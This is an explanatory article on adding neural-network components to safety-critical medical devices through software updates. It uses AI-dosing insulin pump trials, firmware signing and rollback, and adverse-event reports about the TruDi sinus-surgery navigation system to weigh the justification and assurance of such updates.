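# AI components added to safety-critical medical devices by software update: justification and assurance

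## What is at issue when an update adds AI to a medical device?

Many medical devices, including insulin pumps, pacemakers and radiotherapy machines, depend on software that the manufacturer can often replace after the device has reached the patient. Over the past decade, manufacturers have also put machine learning into medical devices, meaning software whose behaviour comes from data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. An update can therefore add a machine-learning component to a device that a patient already wears or has implanted. Whether that is a good idea depends largely on what the device does, what the new component does in it, and what the patient had before.

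### Firmware and safety-critical devices

The software involved is mostly firmware, which is stored in a device to control its hardware directly. In a pump, firmware turns the motor, reads the buttons and sounds the alarm.

Manufacturers update firmware even in implants. On 23 August 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved new firmware for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, by then part of Abbott, according to an FDA notice reprinted by BioSpace. The update fixed security flaws and did not involve AI, but installing it carried risks. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, listed these as an incomplete installation that restores the old firmware, loss of the patient's settings, and loss of function, each at a rate well below 1%. The recall covered about 465,000 pacemakers, so a problem in even one in a thousand would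 affect about 465 people. Abbott advised that patients who depend on pacing should get the update only where temporary pacing was available.

A pacemaker is a safety-critical device because a wrong action, or a failure to act, can seriously injure or kill the patient. Both kinds of failure have occurred in hospital infusion pumps. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) describes a pump whose software did not filter out key bounce, where one key press registers more than once. As a result, 20 mL became 200 mL, and the overdoses injured or killed patients. In another pump, a programming error stopped delivery, the pressure in the patient's skull rose, and brain death followed.

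Fu says software needs its own methods of checking because small errors in it can have large effects. A one-inch nail made 1.0001 inches long is still usable, but someone who confuses hours with minutes on an infusion pump can deliver a drug at 60 times the intended rate. Correct results at the tested values also don't guarantee correct results between them. A radiotherapy machine that gives the right dose at 20 and 40 centigray may still give the wrong one at 32.

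### Written rules and learned weights

The classic defence is to write a specification of what the software has to do and compare the code with it. One of Fu's examples of a useful requirement is that delivery must stop if the dose exceeds the patient's prescription. With ordinary code, a reviewer can find the line that compares the dose with the limit and check whether what happens next is right. Tools automate part of this work. Static analysis searches code for faults, and the programming language SPARK Ada lets engineers embed the specification in the code so that a computer can check the code against it.

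A neural component has no such line. It is a part of the device's software whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has derived from data. The usual form is a network of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant (also learned), and f might be a function that turns every negative number into zero. In a network that doses insulin, the inputs to the first layer could be the last two hours of glucose readings and recent doses, and the output of the last layer would be the next dose. The weights start random. During training, a computer runs the network on recorded examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every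 weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of rounds, the result is a table of thousands or millions of numbers.

A reviewer can still check the short code that multiplies and adds, but cannot check the weights the same way, because no single weight means "stop insulin when glucose is low". If the network behaves that way, it does so through the joint effect of many weights, and changing one of them may also alter doses in situations unrelated to low glucose. Engineers therefore have to examine a neural component's behaviour, since they cannot check it line by line against a specification.

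Often there is no complete specification either. Developers train a network to recognize meals in a series of glucose readings largely because nobody can write an exact rule for doing so, and the training examples then serve as the specification. An error in the examples is therefore an error in the requirements, and Fu traces most problems with device software to the requirements stage.

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) describes AI devices as capable of learning over time, so they could perform differently in use than in tests before sale. This is fully true only of an adaptive model, which keeps changing its weights while in use. The weights of a locked model stay fixed until the manufacturer issues another update. If 100,000 pumps carry the same locked model, a test of that model applies to every pump. If the model is adaptive, the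 pumps may hold 100,000 different networks a month later, none of which anybody tested before release. An adaptive model also fits the term *firmware* poorly, since the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, limits the term to programs and data that cannot change while the programs run.

Locking a model's weights doesn't prevent changes in the data it receives. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* of shifts in the patient population and in the instruments that supply the data. For example, a pump's network trained on data from one glucose sensor could do worse when the sensor's maker releases a new version.

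### How an insulin pump forms a loop

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and must get it from outside the body. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A dosing algorithm calculates a dose from the reading, its recent trend and the insulin still active in the body. The pump delivers that dose under the skin, and the sensor measures how glucose responds, which the algorithm uses to calculate the next dose. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* cites this closed loop as an example of AI in a life-critical device. The main danger is too much insulin. The pump cannot take insulin back after delivering it, and even fast-acting kinds keep lowering glucose for several hours. An ordinary pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot raise glucose. The brain runs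 almost entirely on glucose, so a large overdose leads to confusion, then possibly to seizures, unconsciousness and death, all within hours, and at night perhaps without anyone noticing. Too little insulin is also dangerous, but it usually leaves more time to act.

### Three kinds of change, and two updates to one pump

Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 people using such a pump. The pump's current dosing algorithm uses model predictive control, which forecasts glucose with equations and selects the insulin dose that gives the best forecast. The manufacturer is considering two updates, each with a locked model and based on systems that researchers have tested in patients.

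The replacement update swaps the existing dosing algorithm for a neural network that imitates it. Engineers run the old algorithm on many situations, record its doses, and train the network to give the same ones. If the imitation is good, the wearer notices no difference. The main advantage is that the network needs less computation, so a small processor can run it. Trials have already compared such a network with the algorithm it imitates.

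The new-function update keeps the old algorithm and adds a network that detects meals and doses for them without input from the wearer. At present the wearer has to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate content, and if the wearer forgets, glucose can stay high for hours. The network would detect the rise in glucose after eating and trigger a dose. Its worst mistake would be to give insulin for a meal the wearer did not eat. This could happen when a sensor recovers from a falsely low reading, for instance, because the recovery can look like the rise after a meal. Real manufacturers have added functions in this way to devices already on sale, among them the maker of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery.

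In every situation, engineers can compare the replacement update's dose with the dose the old algorithm would have given. The old algorithm may be wrong too, but at least there is a history of its errors. The new-function update has no predecessor to compare it with. Checking whether it was right requires knowing whether the person was eating, and food diaries are poor records of that.

An update can also leave the firmware unchanged and add a neural network on a phone or server to interpret the device's data. The network might read a month of pump data and suggest different settings. An error can still hurt someone, but a person has a chance to catch it before it affects insulin delivery. That protection disappears if the phone can send commands to the pump without a human decision. The FDA accordingly focuses its oversight on software that controls an implanted or body-worn device, for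 example by changing its settings, wherever that software runs.

Either firmware update would run one calculation every five minutes, which is 288 a day for each wearer and 28.8 million a day for 100,000 wearers. A fault that occurred once in a billion calculations would appear about every five weeks across those wearers. Every pump would hold the same weights, so if the network handled a situation badly, every pump would have that weakness.

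### How many authorised devices resemble this

The usual count of AI in medicine comes from the FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) found 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026; the FDA had last updated the list on 4 September. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Each entry is an authorisation, so new versions of one product count again, and Alshahrani estimates that there are about 1,195 distinct devices. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds most entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and says the list is not comprehensive. According to Mesko, none of the devices uses generative AI.

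Very few of the 1,614 entries on the list resemble a pump that uses a neural network to set doses, and 1,230 of them are in radiology. Windecker and colleagues found that of the 903 devices listed at the end of August 2024, 664 were software alone and only 6 (0.7%) were implants.

Treatment is also rare among these devices. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 listings of January 2026 by function and placed 104 of them (7.7%) under treatment. The number that actually treat patients is smaller, because the category includes software for planning radiotherapy and guiding surgery. Radiology and neurology account for 82 of the 104, leaving 22 for all other fields of medicine, including diabetes. An earlier team that sorted 1,016 authorisations into 736 devices similarly found that 84.1% assist in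 assessing patients, as reported in AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*.

The recall record of the few comparable devices is limited and not reassuring. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 2 of the 6 implants. Manufacturers had also recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. In the team's statistical model, the combined devices had about 4.5 times the hazard of recall of software-only devices (95% credible interval 1.9 to 10.7). Six implants are too few to estimate a rate, and hardware brings mechanical and electrical faults unrelated to AI. But an insulin pump is a combined device, so the good record of image-reading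 software can't be assumed to apply to it.

The list does not show how many devices gained their AI through an update. Each entry has six fields, such as the date, the company and the product code, but none records whether the AI came with a new product or was added to an existing one.

### Justification and assurance

Justification and assurance are easy to confuse. A change to the pump is justified if it is worth making and fair to those who bear its risk. Assurance means having good grounds to believe that the change is safe enough. An update can have one without the other. Engineers might show beyond reasonable doubt that the replacement update doses exactly as the old algorithm did, but if the gain is a cheaper processor in next year's model, a wearer could still ask why anyone should change a pump that works. The new-function update plainly benefits people who forget to announce meals,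 but it is much harder to get evidence that it will never mistakenly detect a meal and dose for it.

An update can reduce total harm and still be unfair to some wearers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new-function update prevented 500 emergencies a year from high glucose and caused 5 from low glucose. Those five might happen to people who had never missed a meal dose, who stood to gain nothing from the update and received it only because everybody did. Whether the manufacturer may impose that risk, or must let each wearer refuse it, is a question of justification that testing can't answer.

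Assurance depends on the evidence and on the claims it supports. Fu reports a recommendation by the US National Research Council that designers of critical software should state claims about its dependability and support them directly, and adds that the results are only as meaningful as the chosen claims. A manufacturer could truthfully claim that the replacement network matches the old algorithm in 99.9% of calculations. With 100,000 wearers, the remaining 0.1% is 28,800 doses a day. Those doses would hardly matter if they differed by a trace of insulin and were spread thinly over ordinary afternoons. But the claim would still be true if they clustered in the hours when a sleeping person's glucose is already falling, which would make the pump dangerous.

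## How can a neural network fit into a device already in use?

For the replacement update, engineers have to use the pump's dosing algorithm to generate training data, train a network on the data, fit the network into the pump's memory, and install it on 100,000 pumps without interrupting anyone's insulin. A group at the University of Virginia (UVA) has trained such networks and tested them in patients, but the networks ran on equipment outside the pump.

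### What the network takes over

Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, describe UVA's controller, which works in two stages every five minutes. First, a standard piece of code called a Kalman filter combines recent glucose readings and insulin doses into an estimate of the body's current state, including how much insulin is under the skin and in the blood. Then the controller looks for the series of future doses with the lowest total penalty. In simplified form, the penalty at each future step is:

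penalty = Q × (forecast glucose − target)² + κ × (shortfall below 70)² + λ × (extra insulin)²

Glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and the target is a path that leads to 120. The factors Q, κ and λ determine how much each term counts. For instance, Q shrinks when a lot of insulin is already active, which makes dosing more cautious. The pump delivers only the first dose of the best series, and the controller repeats the calculation five minutes later.

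No manageable formula gives the best series, so the controller uses a solver, a program that starts from a guess and improves it round by round. This step uses the most computing resources. For UVA's problem, the solver has to work through a system of 168 equations repeatedly, which takes at least 110 kilobytes (kB) of working memory. The number of rounds also varies with the situation, so it's hard to predict how long a calculation will take or how much battery it will use.

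The network replaces only the solver. Its inputs are the estimated state, the glucose trend and the amount of active insulin, and its output is the next dose. The Kalman filter remains ordinary code, and the alarms and hard limits on delivery could also remain ordinary code in the replacement update. Settings that differ between wearers or change over time can be additional inputs, so one locked model can calculate individual doses for every wearer.

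### Training by imitation

Each training example pairs a situation with the dose the old controller gives in it. Engineers can take the situations from recordings of real wearers or from a simulator. Recordings include real sensor faults and unusual days but few dangerous situations, and it may be unclear whether the wearers agreed to this use.

Castillo and colleagues used only simulated data. They connected the controller to UVA's simulator of type 1 diabetes, which has 100 virtual patients, and varied the size, timing and absorption of meals, physical activity, the type of insulin and the patients' sensitivity to it. They ran 750 simulations of 60 days for each virtual patient, which produced 4.5 million days of data and, at 288 decisions a day, about 1.3 billion pairs. Nobody had to label the pairs, because the controller's own decisions, including its mistakes, were treated as the correct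 answers.

A network trained on a huge data set can still do badly in rare situations, which are often the dangerous ones. Training reduces the average squared error over all examples, and most of the examples are ordinary hours in which glucose barely moves, so a network can get a very good average despite large errors in the rare cases.

To counter this, Castillo and colleagues went through the pairs one at a time and kept each only if it differed enough from all those already kept. They measured difference by both the distance between the situations and the distance between the doses. Including the doses makes the filter keep more examples where a small change in the situation changes the dose sharply. They checked the filtered sets by using the dose from the nearest kept example in place of the controller's. At the coarsest setting, including the doses cut the largest error by a factor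 of 47, while the data set grew only from 11.7 million pairs to 21.8 million. Networks trained on filtered data were about four times as accurate as those trained on the raw data.

The final test used a more finely spaced set of situations, so many of them fell between the training ones. This addresses Fu's warning about errors between tested values. But the set is still a sample, and only a mathematical proof could cover every input in a range.

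Castillo and colleagues also argue that their simulations contained almost everything the network needed. Near the end of the filtering, at the coarsest setting, 98% of new pairs were close to one already kept. At the finest setting 76% were, so about a quarter were still new. The argument applies only to simulated conditions, and the conditions they list as varied don't include sensor faults such as a false low reading.

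This matters more for a network than for the solver it replaces. In an unfamiliar situation, the solver still uses the same equations, but the network extrapolates from its training data, and nothing guarantees that its answer will be close to the solver's.

Imitation is also difficult because the network's doses affect its later inputs. If it gives slightly too much insulin, the wearer drifts into situations that the old controller would have avoided, so the training data may contain few examples of them. The usual remedy is to let the network control simulated patients, record what the old controller would have done in each situation they reach, and retrain the network with these examples added.

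### Shrinking the network and compiling it

The network in Castillo and colleagues' paper takes up 41 kB, or about 10,000 weights if each occupies four bytes. It needs only about 1 kB of working memory because the processor can load one layer at a time. Calculating a dose takes about 36 small matrix multiplications, and the original controller took 180 times as long. The network performs the same operations every time, so engineers can state exactly how long each calculation will take, which is valuable on a processor that also has to turn the motor and sound the alarms.

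If a network is still too big, engineers can store each weight less precisely. Using one byte per weight instead of four would shrink 41 kB to about 10 kB, but one byte can represent only 256 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. They can also delete weights that hardly affect the output, or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Each of these methods changes some doses, so engineers can't rely on the full-size network's accuracy and need to test the shrunken one too.

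A compiler then translates the network into instructions for the pump's processor. Small processors may round numbers differently from the computer that trained the network, or lack circuits for decimal fractions. The last comparison is therefore the most important. Engineers feed the test situations to the finished firmware on a real pump and check its doses against the old controller's.

### Signing, installing and going back

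The manufacturer signs the update so that pumps can reject forgeries. Its computer calculates a short value from the file, called a hash, and combines it with a secret key to produce a signature. Each pump holds a matching public key. The pump calculates the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If anyone has altered even one weight on the way, the hash will be different and the check will fail.

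A valid signature proves that the file came from someone who holds the manufacturer's secret key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the update is safe, because the check treats the file as a string of bytes. A signed network that gives double doses at night would pass too. The infusion pump with the key-bounce fault could have been running correctly signed software.

Installing an update can itself be dangerous, as the 2017 pacemaker update showed. A common precaution is to divide the device's memory into two areas. The old version keeps running in one while the device loads the new version into the other, and the device switches only after checking the whole file. An insulin pump also has to carry over its record of recent doses. If the new version started with an empty record, it would calculate as though no insulin were active and might repeat a dose from an hour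 earlier.

If the new version fails to start, the pump can restart with the old one. This automatic rollback works for crashes, but not for a network that runs smoothly and gives slightly too much insulin. In that case, somebody has to notice the problem in the telemetry, the data that pumps send back to the manufacturer, and order the rollback after patients have already received the extra insulin.

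Rollback also conflicts with security. Old versions still carry valid signatures, even those with known security holes, so an attacker could reinstall one of them on a pump that accepts any signed version. Manufacturers can prevent this by having the pump refuse any version below a minimum number. For the update that replaces the old controller, that minimum would have to stay low enough to allow the last version containing it.

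Keeping the old controller on the pump takes up memory, which is one of the things the network was supposed to save. The manufacturer gets the full saving only by deleting the old controller, but that also removes the quickest way to undo the update. Until then, the pump could run both and compare their doses, as UVA did in its first trial.

### The first trial, in 15 adults

UVA called its network the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. Before the trial, the FDA granted an investigational device exemption, which allows an unapproved device to be tested in people but not sold. Castillo and colleagues describe this network and a later one as the first to deliver insulin to humans.

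Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes who already used an automated pump stayed in a hotel under supervision for two 20-hour sessions. They used the network in one session and the original controller in the other, in random order. According to MedPath's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registration, meals and activities were the same in both sessions, and the experiment took up 18 of the 20 hours.

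*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this trial and UVA's later pilot of a system called AIDANET. The table gives the glucose results of both. Time in range is the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| | First trial: network | First trial: original controller | AIDANET pilot: network | AIDANET pilot: usual care |
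| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.3% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 130.0 | 132.3 | 161.3 | 168.0 |

In the first trial, the two controllers performed almost identically. After adjustment, time in range differed by 0.63 percentage points, or about seven minutes in 18 hours. Time below 70 differed by about one minute. Rodrigues and colleagues report no adverse events.

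The doses are better evidence of how closely one algorithm imitates the other. During the sessions, both algorithms ran at once on the same inputs, although only one controlled the pump. Their recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin an hour, or 0.0026 units per decision. Even if every difference went in the same direction, the total would be only about 0.7 units a day, though a few individual differences could have been large.

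The network calculated a dose in 1.4 milliseconds and the original controller in 8.3, a saving of about sixfold. Castillo and colleagues' paper reports a 180-fold saving, presumably because the two measurements used different hardware or timed different parts of the calculation. The original controller was already fast enough on the trial's equipment, since 8.3 milliseconds is a negligible part of a five-minute cycle. The saving matters on weaker processors, and UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* names insulin pumps as a possible use.

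The trial tested the network's doses but not its installation as firmware, because the controllers ran on a prototyping platform connected to a research pump.

The trial was also too small to show formally that the network is at most a preset margin worse than the original, as stated in its registration. Fifteen people for 18 hours each amounts to 270 hours and 3,240 dosing decisions. The 100,000 pumps in the running example would make that many decisions in about ten seconds.

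### The 11-kilobyte network

AIDANET (Automated Insulin Delivery as Adaptive NETwork) is designed to control glucose without meal announcements, and UVA made a miniature version to fit the hardware of existing devices. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* fully describes the simulated data used in UVA's imitation method, but neither Rodrigues and colleagues nor the pilot's abstract, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), specifies what data trained the miniature version.

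Rodrigues and colleagues put the network's size at 11 "Kb", against about 3,500 for the previous version. Kb strictly means kilobits, but kilobytes are more plausible, since 11 kilobits would hold only about 340 four-byte weights. The reduction is about 300-fold in either unit.

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, eight adults enrolled in the pilot. Six completed it. They used a sensor, a pump and a phone during a short hotel stay and then for a week at home with remote monitoring. They also spent a week on their usual care, a commercial system designed for users to announce meals.

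The glucose results compare two whole systems, so they can't show whether the miniature network performs as well as the controller it imitates. Mean glucose was a little lower with AIDANET. Time below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.9% to 1.6%, or from about 13 to 23 minutes a day. With six people, that rise could easily be chance, but this doesn't show that the risk stayed the same. There were no serious adverse events.

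The researchers then compared the network's small automatic doses with those the original algorithm would have given. In 99% of cases the difference was less than 0.0317 units.

A single error of that size is trivial. In an adult whose glucose falls by a typical 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, it would shift glucose by less than 2 mg/dL. But if the network runs every five minutes, as the UVA controller does, 1% of its daily outputs is about three, and the result gives no upper limit on the error in those three. Across 100,000 wearers, there would be 288,000 such outputs a day.

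The other 99% of errors could also matter if they all went in the same direction. At the limit of 0.0317 units each, 288 errors would add up to about 9 units a day, a substantial part of many adults' daily insulin. This worst case is unlikely because most errors would be below the limit, some would probably cancel out, and the network would normally reduce the next doses when the sensor detected falling glucose. But that correction takes time and relies on the same network that made the errors. One hour of maximum errors in the same direction would total 0.38 units, enough to change glucose by roughly 19 mg/dL in the same adult. A manufacturer should therefore report the average error with its sign and the largest total error over any few hours, as well as the 99% figure.

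Rodrigues and colleagues also report that the network's doses did not deviate when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is reassuring, because any extra insulin at that point would be dangerous, but this may also be the easiest range to match, since the right dose there is usually zero. Matching is harder before glucose gets that low. Insulin delivered at 110 mg/dL, with glucose already falling, has much of its effect over the next few hours, when the person may be below 70. A more useful figure would be the largest error while glucose is normal and falling, especially at night.

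The two trials show that a neural network can closely copy a complex controller, using very little memory, and control glucose in supervised or monitored adults for up to a week without obvious harm. They could not measure the rate of rare failures, and they did not cover a worn-out sensor, an illness with vomiting, or a year of ordinary use.

### Later trials, and the pumps on sale

The largest AIDANET trial with results had 34 participants aged 14 and over. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* (Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, 2025) compared AIDANET without meal announcements with the participants' usual hybrid systems, which adjust insulin automatically but rely on the wearer to announce meals. After five days in a hotel, participants used AIDANET at home for a week. Mean glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL, time below 70 mg/dL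 was non-inferior, and the number of meal doses participants gave themselves fell from four a day to zero. This benefit is larger than any the replacement update could offer, but it supports the case for automatic meal dosing more than the case for imitation.

UVA has since moved beyond imitation to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts the network towards those that score well on a chosen goal. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a trial in 16 adults that adds a module trained this way. The module gives priming boluses (a bolus is a larger single dose, of the kind people take for meals). As with the new-function update, engineers have to judge the module by its effect on glucose. The trial was planned for February to July 2025, and the registration gives no results.

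A larger trial of the same idea, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, is due to enrol 50 adults between April 2026 and April 2027. They will use AIDANET with the added module for four weeks, AIDANET without it for two, and a hybrid system for two. TrialX's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET* listed another trial as recruiting in May 2026. That trial has four-week phases with and without meal announcements, and one in which participants switch between the two as they like. Both trials are several times as long as the pilot, but still too small to reveal rare faults.

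Children are a harder test because a small child needs much less insulin, so the same absolute error has a larger effect. If one unit lowers a child's glucose by 200 mg/dL, an error of 0.0317 units shifts it by about 6 mg/dL. *AIDANET automated insulin delivery for children with type 1 diabetes* describes a three-site study that up to 24 children aged 6 to 13 are to complete. The study tests safety and feasibility, and is too small to establish how well the system works. The algorithm runs on a study phone connected to a modified Tandem Mobi pump.

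No pump on sale appears to use a network of this kind for dosing. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* describes three main classes of algorithm in current commercial systems, including model predictive control. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Full Report* (2026) lists AIDANET among systems still in development. The tubeless version of the Mobi, which the FDA cleared on 12 November 2026, kept the pump's existing Control-IQ+ software, according to secwatch.observer's *Tandem wins FDA 510(k) clearance for tubeless Tandem Mobi insulin pump* (2026).

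## What has happened when AI was added to devices on the market?

No pump on sale appears to use a neural network to set doses, so evidence from ordinary use has to come from other devices. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, and Medtronic's LINQ heart monitors both had AI added after launch, and failures of both have since been reported.

### TruDi and its 2021 software

Sinus surgeons work through the nostrils, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, and often can't see exactly where the tip of an instrument is. The TruDi system shows the tip's position on a scan taken before the operation. A pad produces a magnetic field, a sensor in the tip responds to it, and software calculates the position. The surgeon first has to match the scan to the patient's head with a probe. Surgeons completed the first operations with TruDi on 16 April 2018 at two US sites, according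 to Johnson & Johnson (2018), whose subsidiary Acclarent sold the system.

On 30 September 2021 Acclarent launched a machine-learning software package for TruDi. Acclarent (2021) describes two functions. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so that the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument gets close to them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

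It is unclear how this package was authorised. In January 2020 the FDA had cleared version 2 of TruDi through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance document, republished by Innolitics, extends TruDi's use to surgery at the base of the skull and describes magnetic tracking but not AI. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023. The summary for that version, also republished by Innolitics, compares it directly with the January 2020 version and lists manual editing of segmentations and a 3D view of the path to the target as "software enhancements". It doesn't mention machine learning, and it reports bench tests but no clinical data. The FDA took 28 days to decide, according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*. Acclarent may have concluded that the 2021 package needed no new application,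 which US law allows for some changes.

According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before AI was added to the TruDi device. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these injury cases, TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

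Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The AI Incident Database's *TruPath* dates their operations to 23 June 2022 and 19 May 2023. Each was a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Erin Ralph, the first patient, alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. A clot formed, she had a stroke, and doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the operation, and she had a stroke the same day.

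Fernihough also claims that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, that the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems, and that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Even if the 80% figure is right, its meaning depends on what it measures. If TruSeg's outline of a structure overlaps an expert's by 80%, most of the error could be at the edges, but if TruSeg finds only 80% of structures, it would miss one in five.

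Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The 2020 clearance document names Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Both suits were still open when Reuters published its investigation. More suits may follow, since Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* invites other patients to come forward. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two strokes are not independent evidence about the software.

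From the published descriptions, it's hard to see how the AI would show an instrument in the wrong place. The position comes from the magnetic sensor and from matching the scan to the patient's head, whereas TruSeg and TruPath analyse the scan. A wrong label could prevent a warning, and a wrong route could lead the surgeon towards an artery, but neither should move the icon that marks the instrument's tip. The AI could still have contributed if surgeons relied on the warnings and checked the display less carefully, or the package may have changed other parts of the code.

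An update to TruDi once caused this kind of error. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), software update 2.3.1 made the system show the tip of one type of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent warned that this could lead to leaks of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the skull base. On 21 September 2023 it told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA recorded the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. The recall doesn't explain the two strokes, which happened in balloon operations. But it means that anyone who simply compared TruDi before and after 2021 would also attribute to the AI any faults in other code that changed.

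### What adverse-event reports can show

The TruDi reports come from MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's adverse-event database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and anyone else may report them voluntarily. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million reports a year, and the data will move to a new system in 2026.

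The TruDi figures are striking because of a comparison that the FDA warns against. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the reports are not meant for calculating how often events occur, tracking changes in that rate, or comparing devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and people can file a report without verifying that the device caused the event. The number of reports can also differ from the number of events, because several reports may describe one incident and, as the FDA notes, one report may refer to several. Most importantly, the database doesn't record how often people use a device, so it lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

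Reports may also not show which software version an updated device was running. The FDA's list of the database's fields includes the model, catalogue, lot and clearance numbers, but no software version. Reporters can mention the version in the free text, but don't have to. The clearance number doesn't reliably identify the version either. The 2023 recall record lists version 2.3.1 under the January 2020 clearance, so a TruDi with the 2021 package and one without it could have the same number.

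Engineers can use the reports to decide where to look for faults. One report about Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, alleged that its AI mislabelled fetal body parts. An engineer could check that on stored images within days. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, told Reuters that the report does not indicate any safety issue. Few reports are this specific. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports could still involve software, because a surgeon who sees an instrument shown in the wrong place cannot tell whether the sensor or the code is at fault.

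### Could wider use explain the rise?

Reports rose about ninefold, from 2.7 a year before the package (eight in about three years) to 25 a year after it (100 in about four years). By the exact launch dates, the earlier period lasted nearly three and a half years, which makes the rise more than tenfold. Chance can't plausibly explain this, because at a constant rate about 49 of the 108 reports would have come before the package, and only eight did.

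Growth in use could explain much of the increase in reports, and possibly all of it. To take invented figures, if surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the package and 20,000 a year afterwards, the rate would have been roughly one report per 850 operations in both periods. If use had only doubled, the rate would have risen about fivefold.

The true figures are not public, but TruDi spread widely. It started at two sites in April 2018, and the recall of September 2023 covered 141 units in 29 states and Washington, D.C. The number of hospitals that had it in late 2021 is missing. The types of operation may also have changed, because the 2020 clearance added surgery at the base of the skull, where an error of a few millimetres can do more damage.

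Reporting habits may also have changed. In the 2023 recall notice, Acclarent asked customers to report any problems with the curette, and lawsuits and press coverage tend to prompt reports. If people had only started reporting trivial malfunctions more often, injuries should have become a smaller share of the total. Injuries made up one of the eight earlier reports and about a tenth of the later ones, assuming one report for each of the 10 or more injured people. These similar shares are more consistent with growth in use, or with a real rise in failures of every kind, but they are very weak evidence because the earlier share rests on a single injury.

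The dates of the events would help to separate these explanations. Growth in use should produce a gradual rise, the recall notice should produce a jump after September 2023, and a fault in the AI should produce a jump at each hospital soon after it installed the package. MAUDE has a field for the date of each event, so anyone could look for the first two patterns. Looking for the third requires the manufacturer's records of who installed which version and when. With those records and monthly counts of operations, an analyst could compare the change in event rates at each hospital after installation with the change over the same period at hospitals that had not yet installed the package. To establish the cause of a particular injury, investigators would also need the log from the system used in that operation, to see whether TruSeg or TruPath was on and what the screen showed.

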